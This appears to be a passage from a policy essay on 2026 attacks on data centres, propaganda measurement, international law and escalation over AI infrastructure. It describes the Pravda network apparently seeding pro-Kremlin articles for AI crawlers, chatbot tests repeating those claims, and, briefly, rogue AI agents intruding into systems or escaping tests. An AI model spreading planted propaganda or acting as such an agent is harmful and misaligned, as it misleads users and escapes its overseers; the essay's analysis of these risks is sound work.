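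Others then tried to measure propaganda directly. The monitoring company LetsData found no break in the activity of the networks it follows, according to *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026). Two Ukrainian studies did find dips. One was by the government's Centre for Countering Disinformation, and the Ukrainian news site Texty published a summary of it. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) covers the other, by the research group CAT-UA.

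| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Automated requests from Yandex's network to websites | Down to about 0.4% of the recent peak |
| LetsData | Russia-linked bot networks | Usual weekly rhythm |
| Centre for Countering Disinformation | Suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram, 26 topics in the Ukrainian segment, 6–12 October | Messages down 83.6% on 8 October and 42.6% on 12 October |
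| CAT-UA | Pro-Kremlin messaging on five topics | Down on three topics on 8 and 11 October |

A fall of 83.6 per cent is too large to dismiss, and some operators may well have rented servers from Yandex. But the centre looked at only seven days, two of them before the first strike, so its data cannot show how much activity normally varies. On 10 and 11 October there were more messages than on the day before that strike. The number did not dip again after the partial shutdown at Kaluga, Yandex's largest data centre. The two studies also put the second fall on different days, although they tracked different topics. The centre belongs to a government at war and has an interest in the result, but it concludes only that the effect may be large but short-lived.

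We can't infer anything about supporters of the AfD or Trump from either dip, because the centre studied Ukrainian discussions and CAT-UA's evidence is indirect. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, observes that much of the apparent confirmation came from people describing how social media felt. She blames part of the confusion on platforms reducing outsiders' access to data.

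The number of bots hardly matters to the legality of the strikes. Zelensky presented the strikes as retaliation and the quieter social media as a result. If he had presented the quieter social media as their purpose, the tribunal committee's objection would have applied, because two days with fewer hostile posts is not a military advantage.

### Text written for other countries' models

A state can also aim propaganda at AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, republishes Russian state media and other sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that they are really intended for the software that collects text for AI models and chatbots.

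Measurements of the effect differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim and just under half debunked it. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda sites, mostly on obscure subjects about which better sources had written little.

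The difference comes largely from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and made two of its three versions of each question deliberately difficult, so its figure reflects a stress test more than ordinary use. The smaller study covered few topics and may have missed some weak spots. A third test, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in October 2025, supports this explanation. The institute asked four chatbots 300 questions in five languages, and about 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share rose from roughly a tenth for neutral questions to roughly a quarter for the most loaded ones. All three studies tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

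None of them proves that Russia has changed what a model learned in training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and a chatbot that finds a Pravda article today may repeat it even if the article was never in its training data. A developer can drop a site from search results in minutes, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

It is hard to find a rule of international law that the network breaks. Suppose A publishes the articles on its own sites, and an AI company in B copies them with a crawler. A has not entered any computer in B, so B has little to complain about, even under France's strict view of sovereignty. Nor has A coerced B's government or the company, which chose its own sources. If A's hackers had slipped the same articles into the company's private training data, France would treat that as a breach of sovereignty, even though the model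 could give the same false answers in both cases.

B might still have a case if the articles gave false instructions for voting or incited violence, or if A posed as local newspapers in B and a court accepted Ohlin's argument about self-determination. Otherwise, disabling A's web servers would probably be a greater violation of the law than publishing the articles was. The practical remedy is for developers to exclude known networks and tell users when good sources are scarce. News organisations can help by covering the obscure subjects that only the false articles address.

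### When "propaganda" means any foreign media

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom only by law and where necessary for aims such as national security or public order. A secret operation against a foreign website is hard to fit within those conditions, because readers who lose access cannot learn why or challenge the decision. The Federal News Agency was a poor example of a free press, but it published under its own name. Bloomberg's *Russian News Outlet Says It Was Hit by U.S. Military Cyberattack* reports the agency's claim that the main target of the attack was USA Really, an English-language media project. A government that wanted to disable a real foreign newspaper could describe it in much the same terms.

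Open bans are easier to challenge, but they also encourage other states to impose their own. The European Union suspended RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its General Court upheld the measure against RT's French channel. In May 2024 the Union banned four more outlets, and Russia responded the next month by blocking 81 European ones. Global Voices reports that Russian legislators had already used the American operation of 2018, which was meant to protect American voters, to justify tighter control of the internet inside Russia.

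The word "bot" can also mislead people about opinion in their own country. Many people who celebrated the supposed silence in October assumed that supporters of the AfD or Trump had been Russian machines all along. Heer (2026) replies in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* that many of those who spread lies and hatred online are "our neighbours". If B's government made the same mistake, it might attack a server in A to silence opinions that its own citizens hold.

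A narrower test would depend on conduct rather than viewpoint. B could act against accounts that pretend to be its citizens, false voting instructions, and incitement to violence, whichever side they favour. It would leave critics to answer RT's opinions. The test would miss some effective propaganda, because an openly foreign channel can also lie. But B could apply it without deciding which opinions are acceptable, and could accept the same test for the stations it pays to broadcast into A.

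## How attacks on AI infrastructure could escalate

The legality of an attack on AI infrastructure does not determine whether the victim responds or whether a larger war follows. That depends largely on how the victim understands the attack and what it can do in return. The conflict can grow if the victim retaliates in kind, if the fighting reaches countries that host the computers, if a government mistakes an accident or spying for an attack, or if each side thinks it must strike before the other does.

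### Retaliation in kind

According to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to Russia's largest businesses for months but did not target data centres until October 2026. Russia had begun hitting Ukrainian data centres in September. About two weeks later, Ukraine hit Yandex in what President Volodymyr Zelensky called a response in kind, and it soon struck other companies' sites.

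Each step made the next one easier. Russia's strikes ended whatever restraint had protected data centres, and once Ukraine had explained its first strike as retaliation, it could explain the others the same way. Neither side could tell when they were even, so each government could say that the other had done more.

Retaliation may not have been Ukraine's only motive, because Yandex was also an obvious target for the economic campaign that Benson describes. If Moscow believed that Ukraine would have attacked Yandex anyway, it had nothing to gain by sparing Ukrainian data centres. In his reported remarks, Zelensky did not offer to stop if Russia did.

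The war was already in its fifth year, so the exchange did not turn a small war into a big one. Such an exchange would be riskier between two states at peace. Suppose State B wrecks State A's training cluster but has no comparable cluster of its own. A can't reply in kind, so it attacks something else that B values, perhaps a port or part of the power grid, and B sees that as a serious escalation. Retaliation in kind is easier to limit when both sides have similar things to lose, as the United States and China do in AI.

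Protecting data centres can also lead to escalation. Antoniuk reports that Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, was working with the Defence Ministry on security at Yandex's facilities. Air defences beside a data centre would be a reasonable precaution, but the soldiers operating them would be lawful targets, so the next attack might kill people even if the previous one had hurt nobody.

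### Spread to third countries

Suppose States A and B are at war, and B destroys the data centre that runs A's targeting model. The cloud provider then moves the work to a site in neutral State C. UNIDIR argues that B might, in theory, feel compelled to strike far from the fighting to deny A its computing. A missile strike on C's territory would probably be an armed attack, so C could fight back and ask its allies for help.

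C may have done nothing wrong. The 1907 Hague rules on neutrality do not require a neutral country to stop a belligerent from using its telegraph and telephone cables, provided it treats both sides alike. B would argue that running a targeting model goes well beyond carrying a telegram. Before considering force, B could ask C to make the provider drop the military work. This can succeed. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that used its servers in the Netherlands, where bombing the servers would have meant attacking a NATO member.

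That danger probably makes attackers careful. Ukraine keeps critical data in allied European countries, and there is no public report of a Russian missile strike on it there. A war is more likely to reach such sites through covert sabotage, because the host government can choose not to treat a fire of uncertain origin as an act of war. The attempted arson in Vilnius may have been an example.

A strike on AI infrastructure can disrupt services in countries that were not attacked. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* describes widespread disruption in other countries where Yandex operates, and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) mentions complaints from users abroad. Losing a taxi app would not draw a government into a war, but a government whose hospitals had lost their records would be under pressure to respond.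 The Gulf strikes affected a host country, an American owner and customers from elsewhere, so one attack can give several governments a grievance.

### Mistaking an accident or a spy for an attack

Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or a bug in the code. Suppose state A's largest run collapses and its engineers can't explain why. Security staff search the network and find spyware from state B. A decides that B sabotaged the run and disables one of B's clusters. B had only been reading files, so it considers the attack unprovoked and retaliates.

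Finding B's spyware after a failed run is weak evidence that B sabotaged it. Suppose B sabotages 20 of A's 1,000 large runs, and all 20 fail. Of the other 980, one in five (196) fails by accident, and B has spyware in half of those 196. A would then find spyware after 20 acts of sabotage and 98 accidents. If A blamed B every time, it would be right in only 17 per cent of cases. These figures are invented, but blaming B would usually be a mistake wherever spying and accidents were common and sabotage was rare.

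An attack may also come from an AI agent acting without orders. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own models. If the two companies had been in rival states during a crisis, the victim's government could have blamed the other state's intelligence service in those four days.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack and players advise the American president on a response. RAND ran the exercise four times. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. If the United States blamed China for an attack by rogue agents, it might threaten a government whose help it needed to shut the agents down.

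Doubt about who is behind an attack can also slow a crisis down. In cyber crisis games described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. A government that is wrongly certain is therefore more dangerous than one that knows it is guessing, and officials who have spent months expecting sabotage become certain too easily.

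Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its own strength, and both sides might go to war expecting to win.

Experts on panels summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected such miscalculations to become more likely as AI improves, partly because governments can see so little of each other's work. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps attributes much of the danger to the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. But it would also give governments less time to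 check a false alarm, and the uncertainty would continue after a company announced AGI, because its rivals would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Pressure to act first

If state A leads state B in AI, B may attack because it thinks A will soon be too far ahead to stop, even if A has threatened nobody. A may attack because it thinks B is about to destroy A's computing clusters. That fear is strongest if A's cyber weapons and defences run on the same clusters, since A might have little left to retaliate with if it waited. Each side then takes the other's preparations as proof that an attack is coming.

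AI itself might strengthen the temptation to strike first. In Senate testimony, Jim Mitre of RAND said that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks (Washington Times, 2025). But the victim would still have missiles and, in the case of the United States or China, nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

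*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. In the model, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and pre-emptive strikes add instability. Such a result depends on the values the modeller assigns to winning, losing and fighting, and real governments may fear war more, or superintelligence less, than those values imply.

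*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is more reassuring, concluding from three scenarios that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with MAIM, which focuses on the state that is behind. A plausible explanation is that the leader would know what its system could do and might trust it to win the war, whereas the follower would have to go to war on the basis of a forecast.

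### How earlier cyber operations ended

Research on past cyber operations mostly finds restraint. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, covers cyber incidents between hostile states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries had any, and the incidents were limited in scale. *Invisible Digital Front*, a later study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared cyberattacks with physical fighting in Ukraine in the years after 2014, using further data from Syria, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Military responses to hacking are rare enough that people still cite Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building used by Hamas hackers, which happened when the two sides were already exchanging fire.

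Public opinion surveys support the same conclusion. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks they thought were about as serious. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional terrorism against infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. Ruining a training run kills nobody, so these results suggest that voters would not demand a war over it. They are weaker evidence of what a president would do after a secret briefing.

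This restraint might not protect frontier AI, for two reasons. The incidents that scholars have counted were mostly spying, defacement and temporary disruption, and no government believed its future depended on them. States may also have held back because they could do little more. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that technical and practical limits kept cyber operations small. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to loosen these limits, so if much of the past restraint came from inability, it is a poor guide to how states will act in future.

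The closest test involving a target that matters for national survival is a wargame about nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, published in 2023 by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes the game, which had 580 players. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable to hacking, and some had a means of hacking the enemy's. Vulnerability encouraged players to hand launch decisions to subordinates or machines, but it did not push them into using nuclear weapons first. The ability to hack the enemy was more worrying, because overconfidence in it led players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

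Applied to AI, this suggests that the bigger danger would be B's confidence that it could switch off A's project at will, and that A would not attack merely because it discovered a hole in its own cluster's defences. MAIM's proponents want states to prepare such means of sabotage, and the experiment gives some reason to think that this would make them bolder. The comparison is limited because the players knew that a nuclear war could destroy their own country, whereas a government might persuade itself that one act of sabotage would settle the AI race with little harm to itself.

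Rendall and colleagues see other reasons for restraint. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if its rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence is the least durable of these reasons, since one alarming demonstration could end it.

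### Exercises on conflict over advanced AI

RAND has also studied how officials might react to news that a rival is close to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players acting as senior American officials first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached AGI itself and asked for government help.

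The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety had the same intelligence but were willing to give up some advantage over China in exchange for an understanding with it. Bypassing the usual procedures could also mean that nobody asks whether the report from China was accurate, so the players most inclined to take risks were proposing to remove a check on their own mistakes.

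Two Moonshots can't show how a crisis would escalate, because the players only advised the American side. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, includes rival teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The escalation began with a trade restriction, but the moderator decided how it affected those odds, so the session is better evidence of what an expert finds plausible than of what Beijing would do.

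These exercises are small. Each of RAND's lasts two hours, and Girven says they are meant to prepare officials rather than to predict events. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They call for games run as experiments, which would repeat a crisis many times while changing one thing, such as whether the players believed that AGI would give a lasting advantage. With six runs and no comparison group, Two Moonshots can suggest that this belief drives aggression but cannot measure by how much.

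### Striking machines instead of people

The best argument for attacking computers is that it can spare lives. Meduza reported that nobody was hurt in the first strike on Yandex. When Zelensky spoke about it, he also mentioned two Russian strikes that killed 29 people in Pryluky, five of them children, and more than 30 in Kramatorsk. He said Ukraine would respond to those too but would never target children. After such losses, burning a server hall is far less cruel than other responses a country could choose.

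Attacking machines can also let a leader respond without starting a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American drone, President Donald Trump called off air strikes that he said might have killed 150 people. American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead, and the crisis subsided. This example supports the argument only if Trump would have bombed Iran had a cyberattack not been available, and he might instead have done nothing.

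Attacks on data centres therefore save lives only if they replace deadlier attacks. The strikes on Pryluky and Kramatorsk came while Russia was also attacking Ukrainian data centres, so the data centre campaign did not replace attacks that killed people. Governments may also attack data centres more often if they think no one will die. OBrien expects data centres to become targets even in conflicts short of war. If leaders attack them in disputes they would otherwise have left to diplomats, there will be more crises, some of which will end badly.

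### Hotlines, declared thresholds, notice and reversibility

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Chinese university, cites such Cold War links as a model for building trust over AI in small, practical steps. A more recent precedent is the set of channels for cyber incidents that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 2013. The Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

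A hotline would have changed little in the exchange of attacks in September and October 2026. Russia and Ukraine knew who was attacking whom, and neither was acting on a misunderstanding. Either government could have used a hotline to offer to stop hitting data centres, but the two could already communicate through the channels they used to arrange prisoner exchanges.

The channel could be far more useful to A and B. A could tell B that an agent had escaped from a company's tests, or ask whether B knew anything about a failed training run. B's denial would not prove much, since a saboteur would also deny involvement. The channel would work better if the two sides had agreed beforehand what technical evidence to exchange. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if an American project pauses because of imminent catastrophic risk, Washington should tell China and,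 ideally, provide evidence that China can verify. It also recommends detailed plans in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack the project. Officials should write those plans well before they need them, because the Two Moonshots players had trouble judging technical claims even in a calm setting.

A state can declare a threshold to tell its opponent what will bring a response. After Russia's first strikes, Ukraine could have announced that it would answer further strikes by attacking Yandex. Moscow would then have known the consequence and had about two weeks to change course. It might well have carried on, because it trusted its air defences or valued the damage to Ukraine's economy more than Yandex's servers. Ukraine would also have been threatening to attack a site that it had not shown to be military.

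Mazarr considers intelligence about rival AI projects too unreliable to justify an attack, so a threshold based on the type of attack would be clearer than one based on the project. If a state announced that it would treat the physical destruction of a training cluster as an armed attack, a rival would not have to guess what it meant. But the rival might take the announcement as permission for anything milder, including corrupting data.

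Even a day's warning would have let many businesses copy their most important files, saving some of the customer data that Yandex permanently lost. It would also have given Russia's air defences a day to prepare, so Ukraine had a strong military reason to say nothing. Ukraine did acknowledge its strikes quickly, so Russia did not have to guess who was responsible. A covert saboteur would neither warn the target beforehand nor acknowledge the attack afterwards.

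Reversible action would probably have made the most difference. If Ukraine had been able to interrupt Yandex's services without destroying anything, it could have offered to stop as soon as Russia did. It could not offer to undo the fire damage, and the repairs continued whatever Russia did next. But a brief outage would have been a mild response to the destruction of Ukrainian data centres, and Yandex's engineers might have restored service before Moscow felt any pressure.

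Sabotage of a training run is harder to reverse than an outage. Even if the attacking state disclosed which data it had corrupted, the target state's engineers would have to trust that the list was complete.

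## What precedent the attacks set, and proposals for restraint

The strikes of 2026 may influence how governments treat data centres in later wars. Leaders can copy an attack within weeks, as Ukraine did after Russia's strikes in September. The law changes much more slowly, and it depends on both what governments hit and what they say about their attacks.

### How an attack becomes a precedent

A drone strike does not legally bind other states, because international law has no system of binding precedent like that of English or American courts. Even a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in the case. But state conduct can create customary law if the practice is general and consistent and states believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice alone is not enough. For example, governments everywhere roll out red carpets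 for visiting presidents, but they do so as a courtesy, so a president who doesn't get one has no legal claim.

Suppose State B bombs State A's data centre and gives a legal reason. The law may change if other states accept that reason and act on it themselves over the years. If they reject it, the attack is just a breach of existing law. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that customary law can form quickly, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests are most at stake. For AI infrastructure, those states must include the United States and China.

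An attack's effect on the law also depends on how the attacker justifies it. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but claims to fall within an exception. If state B bombs a data centre in state A and falsely claims that A's army uses it, B still concedes that it needed a military reason. An attacker that claimed a right to bomb any data centre would do more damage to the law.

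Secret acts contribute very little to precedent, because other states have to know about a practice before they can accept or reject it. If state B corrupts state A's training data and denies it, B cannot later cite the sabotage as proof that the law allows sabotage.

### Military use and retaliation as excuses

Iran and Russia both said that the data centres they hit served enemy forces. Neither has proved it, but on the Court's reasoning both claims support the existing ban on attacking civilian objects. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the first Yandex strike differently, telling journalists "We hit back", according to Meduza. Retaliation is no exception to the ban, at least for a party to Additional Protocol I such as Ukraine, so his remark does not confirm the ban in the same way. It may not have been a legal claim, since presidents often speak to journalists without considering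 customary law.

Russia has also excused its attacks as retaliation. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) quotes President Vladimir Putin on his forces' attacks on Ukraine's power infrastructure: "Yes, we are doing this. But who started it?" He then mentioned the strike on the Crimean bridge. The exchange over data centres therefore continued an older habit, on both sides, of justifying attacks this way.

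*Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, argues that both countries describe the power grids, ports and warehouses they hit as military, and that the facts decide who is right. Checking the facts is the correct way to test a claim of military use, but it does not help judge a claim of retaliation.

Retaliation is the easier excuse to copy, because a government whose own data centre has been attacked can use it without any intelligence about the target. Unlike retaliation, though, an unproved claim of military use can excuse a first strike, and B could make such a claim about nearly every large cloud site in A. If other governments never ask for evidence, false claims of military use will probably do more harm than retaliation in the long run.

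### Official and corporate reactions

Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of hitting data centres on 23 September to disrupt air-raid alerts, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Because the accusation is about danger to people rather than lost computing, Ukraine could make it without a special rule for AI infrastructure.

In July, between the Gulf strikes and those in Ukraine and Russia, the ICRC asked UN members to develop a shared understanding of the risks when armed forces use civilian data centres, and to find practical ways to protect them. In an accompanying working paper, the ICRC describes technology companies' infrastructure as civilian but accepts that it loses protection if it becomes a military objective. In both documents, the ICRC therefore places some of the responsibility on armies that rent commercial clouds.

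UNIDIR, a research institute whose analysis does not commit any member state, pointed out in April that no public information showed whether the Amazon sites were contributing directly to military operations. Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser and the founder of a data centre think tank, has called data centres high-priority military targets and wants Europe to overhaul how it builds AI infrastructure, according to *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026). This is his own assessment of the danger and has no bearing on whether attacking data centres is lawful.

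Companies have mostly treated the strikes as a business problem, and their statements do not form customary law anyway. Amazon has committed to replacing its damaged equipment. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably assure customers that the Gulf disruptions will not recur, and notes that insuring such assets there has become more expensive.

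It is harder to tell whether governments outside the two wars think these particular strikes were legal. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that a state's silence can be evidence of acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Some governments may have protested privately. Others may have condemned a whole bombardment with homes and airports in mind, which would leave their view of the strikes on data centres unclear.

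### The narrow precedent and the broad one

Governments could conclude from the 2026 attacks only that an army may hit a data centre that serves enemy forces during a war. Or they could conclude, much more broadly, that a rival's AI capacity is itself a legitimate target, whatever a particular building is used for and perhaps even in peacetime.

The record supports the narrow precedent, mainly because it applies the existing definition of a military objective to a new kind of building. The attackers who alleged military use relied on that definition, whether or not their claims about each site were true, and the ICRC also accepts it.

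The attacks give the broad precedent little support. In late September Russia hit data centres in two Kyiv office buildings. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Datagroup's centre kept its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova's had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. The report does not suggest that Russia was trying to stop AI research.

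The damage Ukraine's strikes did to Russian AI looks like a side effect, though Kyiv may well have welcomed it. The strikes hit buildings that held training clusters, but AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) describes the third Yandex strike as part of a widening campaign against infrastructure deep inside Russia, and Zelensky did not claim a right to stop Yandex from training models.

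Iran came closest to making the broad claim. In March the Revolutionary Guards declared that companies and institutions in the Middle East with ties to 18 American technology and AI firms were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. Choosing targets by their corporate ties goes a long way towards treating a whole industry as the enemy. But Iran was at war, it had alleged military use of the Amazon sites, and it has carried out only a small part of what it threatened. Public statements can also help form customary law, so governments that object to Iran's list have good reason to say so publicly.

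No government has publicly destroyed a training cluster and given the unfinished model as its reason. An attack justified that way would be the real test of the precedent.

### Who would lose from the broad precedent

The United States and China own the most computing capacity, so in absolute terms they would lose the most from a rule that allowed attacks on AI capacity. Smaller AI powers could lose a larger share of their capacity. Suppose State A has 200 large data centres of equal size and State C has five. If an enemy destroys three in each country, State A loses 1.5 per cent of its capacity and State C loses 60 per cent.

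The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, expects most American and Chinese data centres to stay within those countries' borders, which gives them some protection. American companies' sites in the Gulf have much less. If the broad precedent took hold, host countries would face attacks over a contest mainly between the United States and China.

The same two powers may also be the best able to strike, and each might want the right to attack the other's clusters. But customary law doesn't reserve rights for great powers. If Washington claimed that it could destroy a Chinese cluster because of what the cluster might produce, Beijing could say the same about an American one, and Iran could say it about Stargate UAE. Whichever country was ahead would find the claim least attractive. A government that thought it was falling behind might accept the risk to its own sites,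 so a shared interest in restraint may not last.

### How the Emirates have changed their plans

Governments can prepare for more attacks without accepting them as lawful. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes a review of the Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings, instead of a single site in Abu Dhabi. Officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

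The first phase, the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. G42, the Emirati company in charge, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously. OpenAI also reported good progress. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect the cost.

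Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Moving it out of commercial sites would help them meet what Klonowska and Schmitt call the defender's duty to protect civilians. Spreading the campus out less clearly protects civilians, because it may put a possible target near more towns.

The Emirates have a lot invested in this plan, having agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other technology. They can protect that investment with concrete and interceptors without anyone else's agreement. But these defences do nothing to discourage the view that the campus is a target. Defending a civilian building does not turn it into a military objective, but Iran might still cite the air defences as evidence of the campus's military importance.

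### Six ways to restrain attacks

Governments could also try to make attacks less likely through promises, new law or threats. Most of the options below adapt arrangements that already exist for other purposes.

| Option | Who would have to agree | How others would notice a breach | Could a dual-use site qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to attack civilian data centres or peacetime training runs | Each state for itself, above all the United States and China | Easily after a missile strike, but perhaps never after data corruption | In peacetime, yes. In war, only if the pledge covered shared sites |
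| Special protection like that of nuclear power stations | States that joined a new treaty or amended the Protocol | Physical damage is visible, but hidden military use is not | Yes, up to a limit on military use |
| Exchange of site lists, as between India and Pakistan | Two rivals | Damage to a listed site | Yes, if its owner listed it |
| Digital emblem | States, once engineers have settled the standards | Signs of interference in a marked system | Only the medical or relief systems inside it |
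| Declared national response | Nobody else | The victim's own investigation | Yes, but its legal status would not change |
| Talks in the UN Global Mechanism | All UN members, by consensus | States would accuse each other, with no court to decide | States would have to settle this in the talks |

A pledge to spare civilian data centres in wartime would mostly repeat existing law. It could still help if states agreed on what "civilian" covers, such as whether it includes a hall where an army rents 3 per cent of the servers. A pledge not to interfere with training runs in peacetime would add more, because Corn and Jensen consider some sabotage of training data lawful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which would rule out such sabotage between the two countries that matter most.

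A government can make such a pledge alone. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, and more than 30 countries followed, though Russia and China did not. Anyone with a good radar can detect a breach, because a shattered satellite leaves debris in orbit. Corrupted training data leaves no such trace, so both sides could keep suspecting each other of cheating without ever proving it.

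Supporters of MAIM would object that the pledge protects reckless projects as well as harmless ones. The two governments could answer this objection by limiting the pledge to projects that accept agreed inspections. If A then refused inspectors, B's pledge would no longer protect A's project, though sabotage would still have to pass the ordinary legal tests.

Data centres could be protected by a rule modelled on Article 56 of Additional Protocol I. That article protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Under a similar rule for data centres, a state could no longer bomb a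 shared data hall merely because its enemy's army occasionally used a few servers there.

The analogy with nuclear reactors is weak because burning a server hall mainly deprives people of services and doesn't poison a region, as a reactor fire can. An attack on a cluster holding a dangerous AI system might conceivably let the system escape, but destroying the computers seems more likely to stop it. The case for special protection is stronger for data centres that keep hospitals and payments running than for training clusters, because civilians depend immediately on those services.

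It would also be difficult to get the right states to agree. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties to the Protocol, and the United States has long objected to Article 56. Russia and Ukraine were both bound by the article, but Russian forces still fought their way into Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. Stronger protection for data centres would tempt armies to hide their computing there, and an enemy would struggle to tell occasional military use from regular support.

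India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every January since 1992, including after the Kargil war of 1999. The agreement covers research reactors and enrichment plants as well as power stations, so neither side has to prove that a site is civilian. This makes it the most promising model for protecting large training clusters, nearly all of which could also be useful to an army.

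Two rivals could list every cluster above an agreed size. They would give away little about the biggest commercial sites, because outsiders already track their construction, but they would be reluctant to list secret military ones. An unlisted site would be no worse off than it is now. The lists would be less useful against hacking unless the agreement also banned interference with data, because the Indian and Pakistani text covers destruction and damage. The agreement would also need a rule for sites abroad, since a Chinese promise to spare clusters in the United States would not protect an American company's servers in the Emirates.

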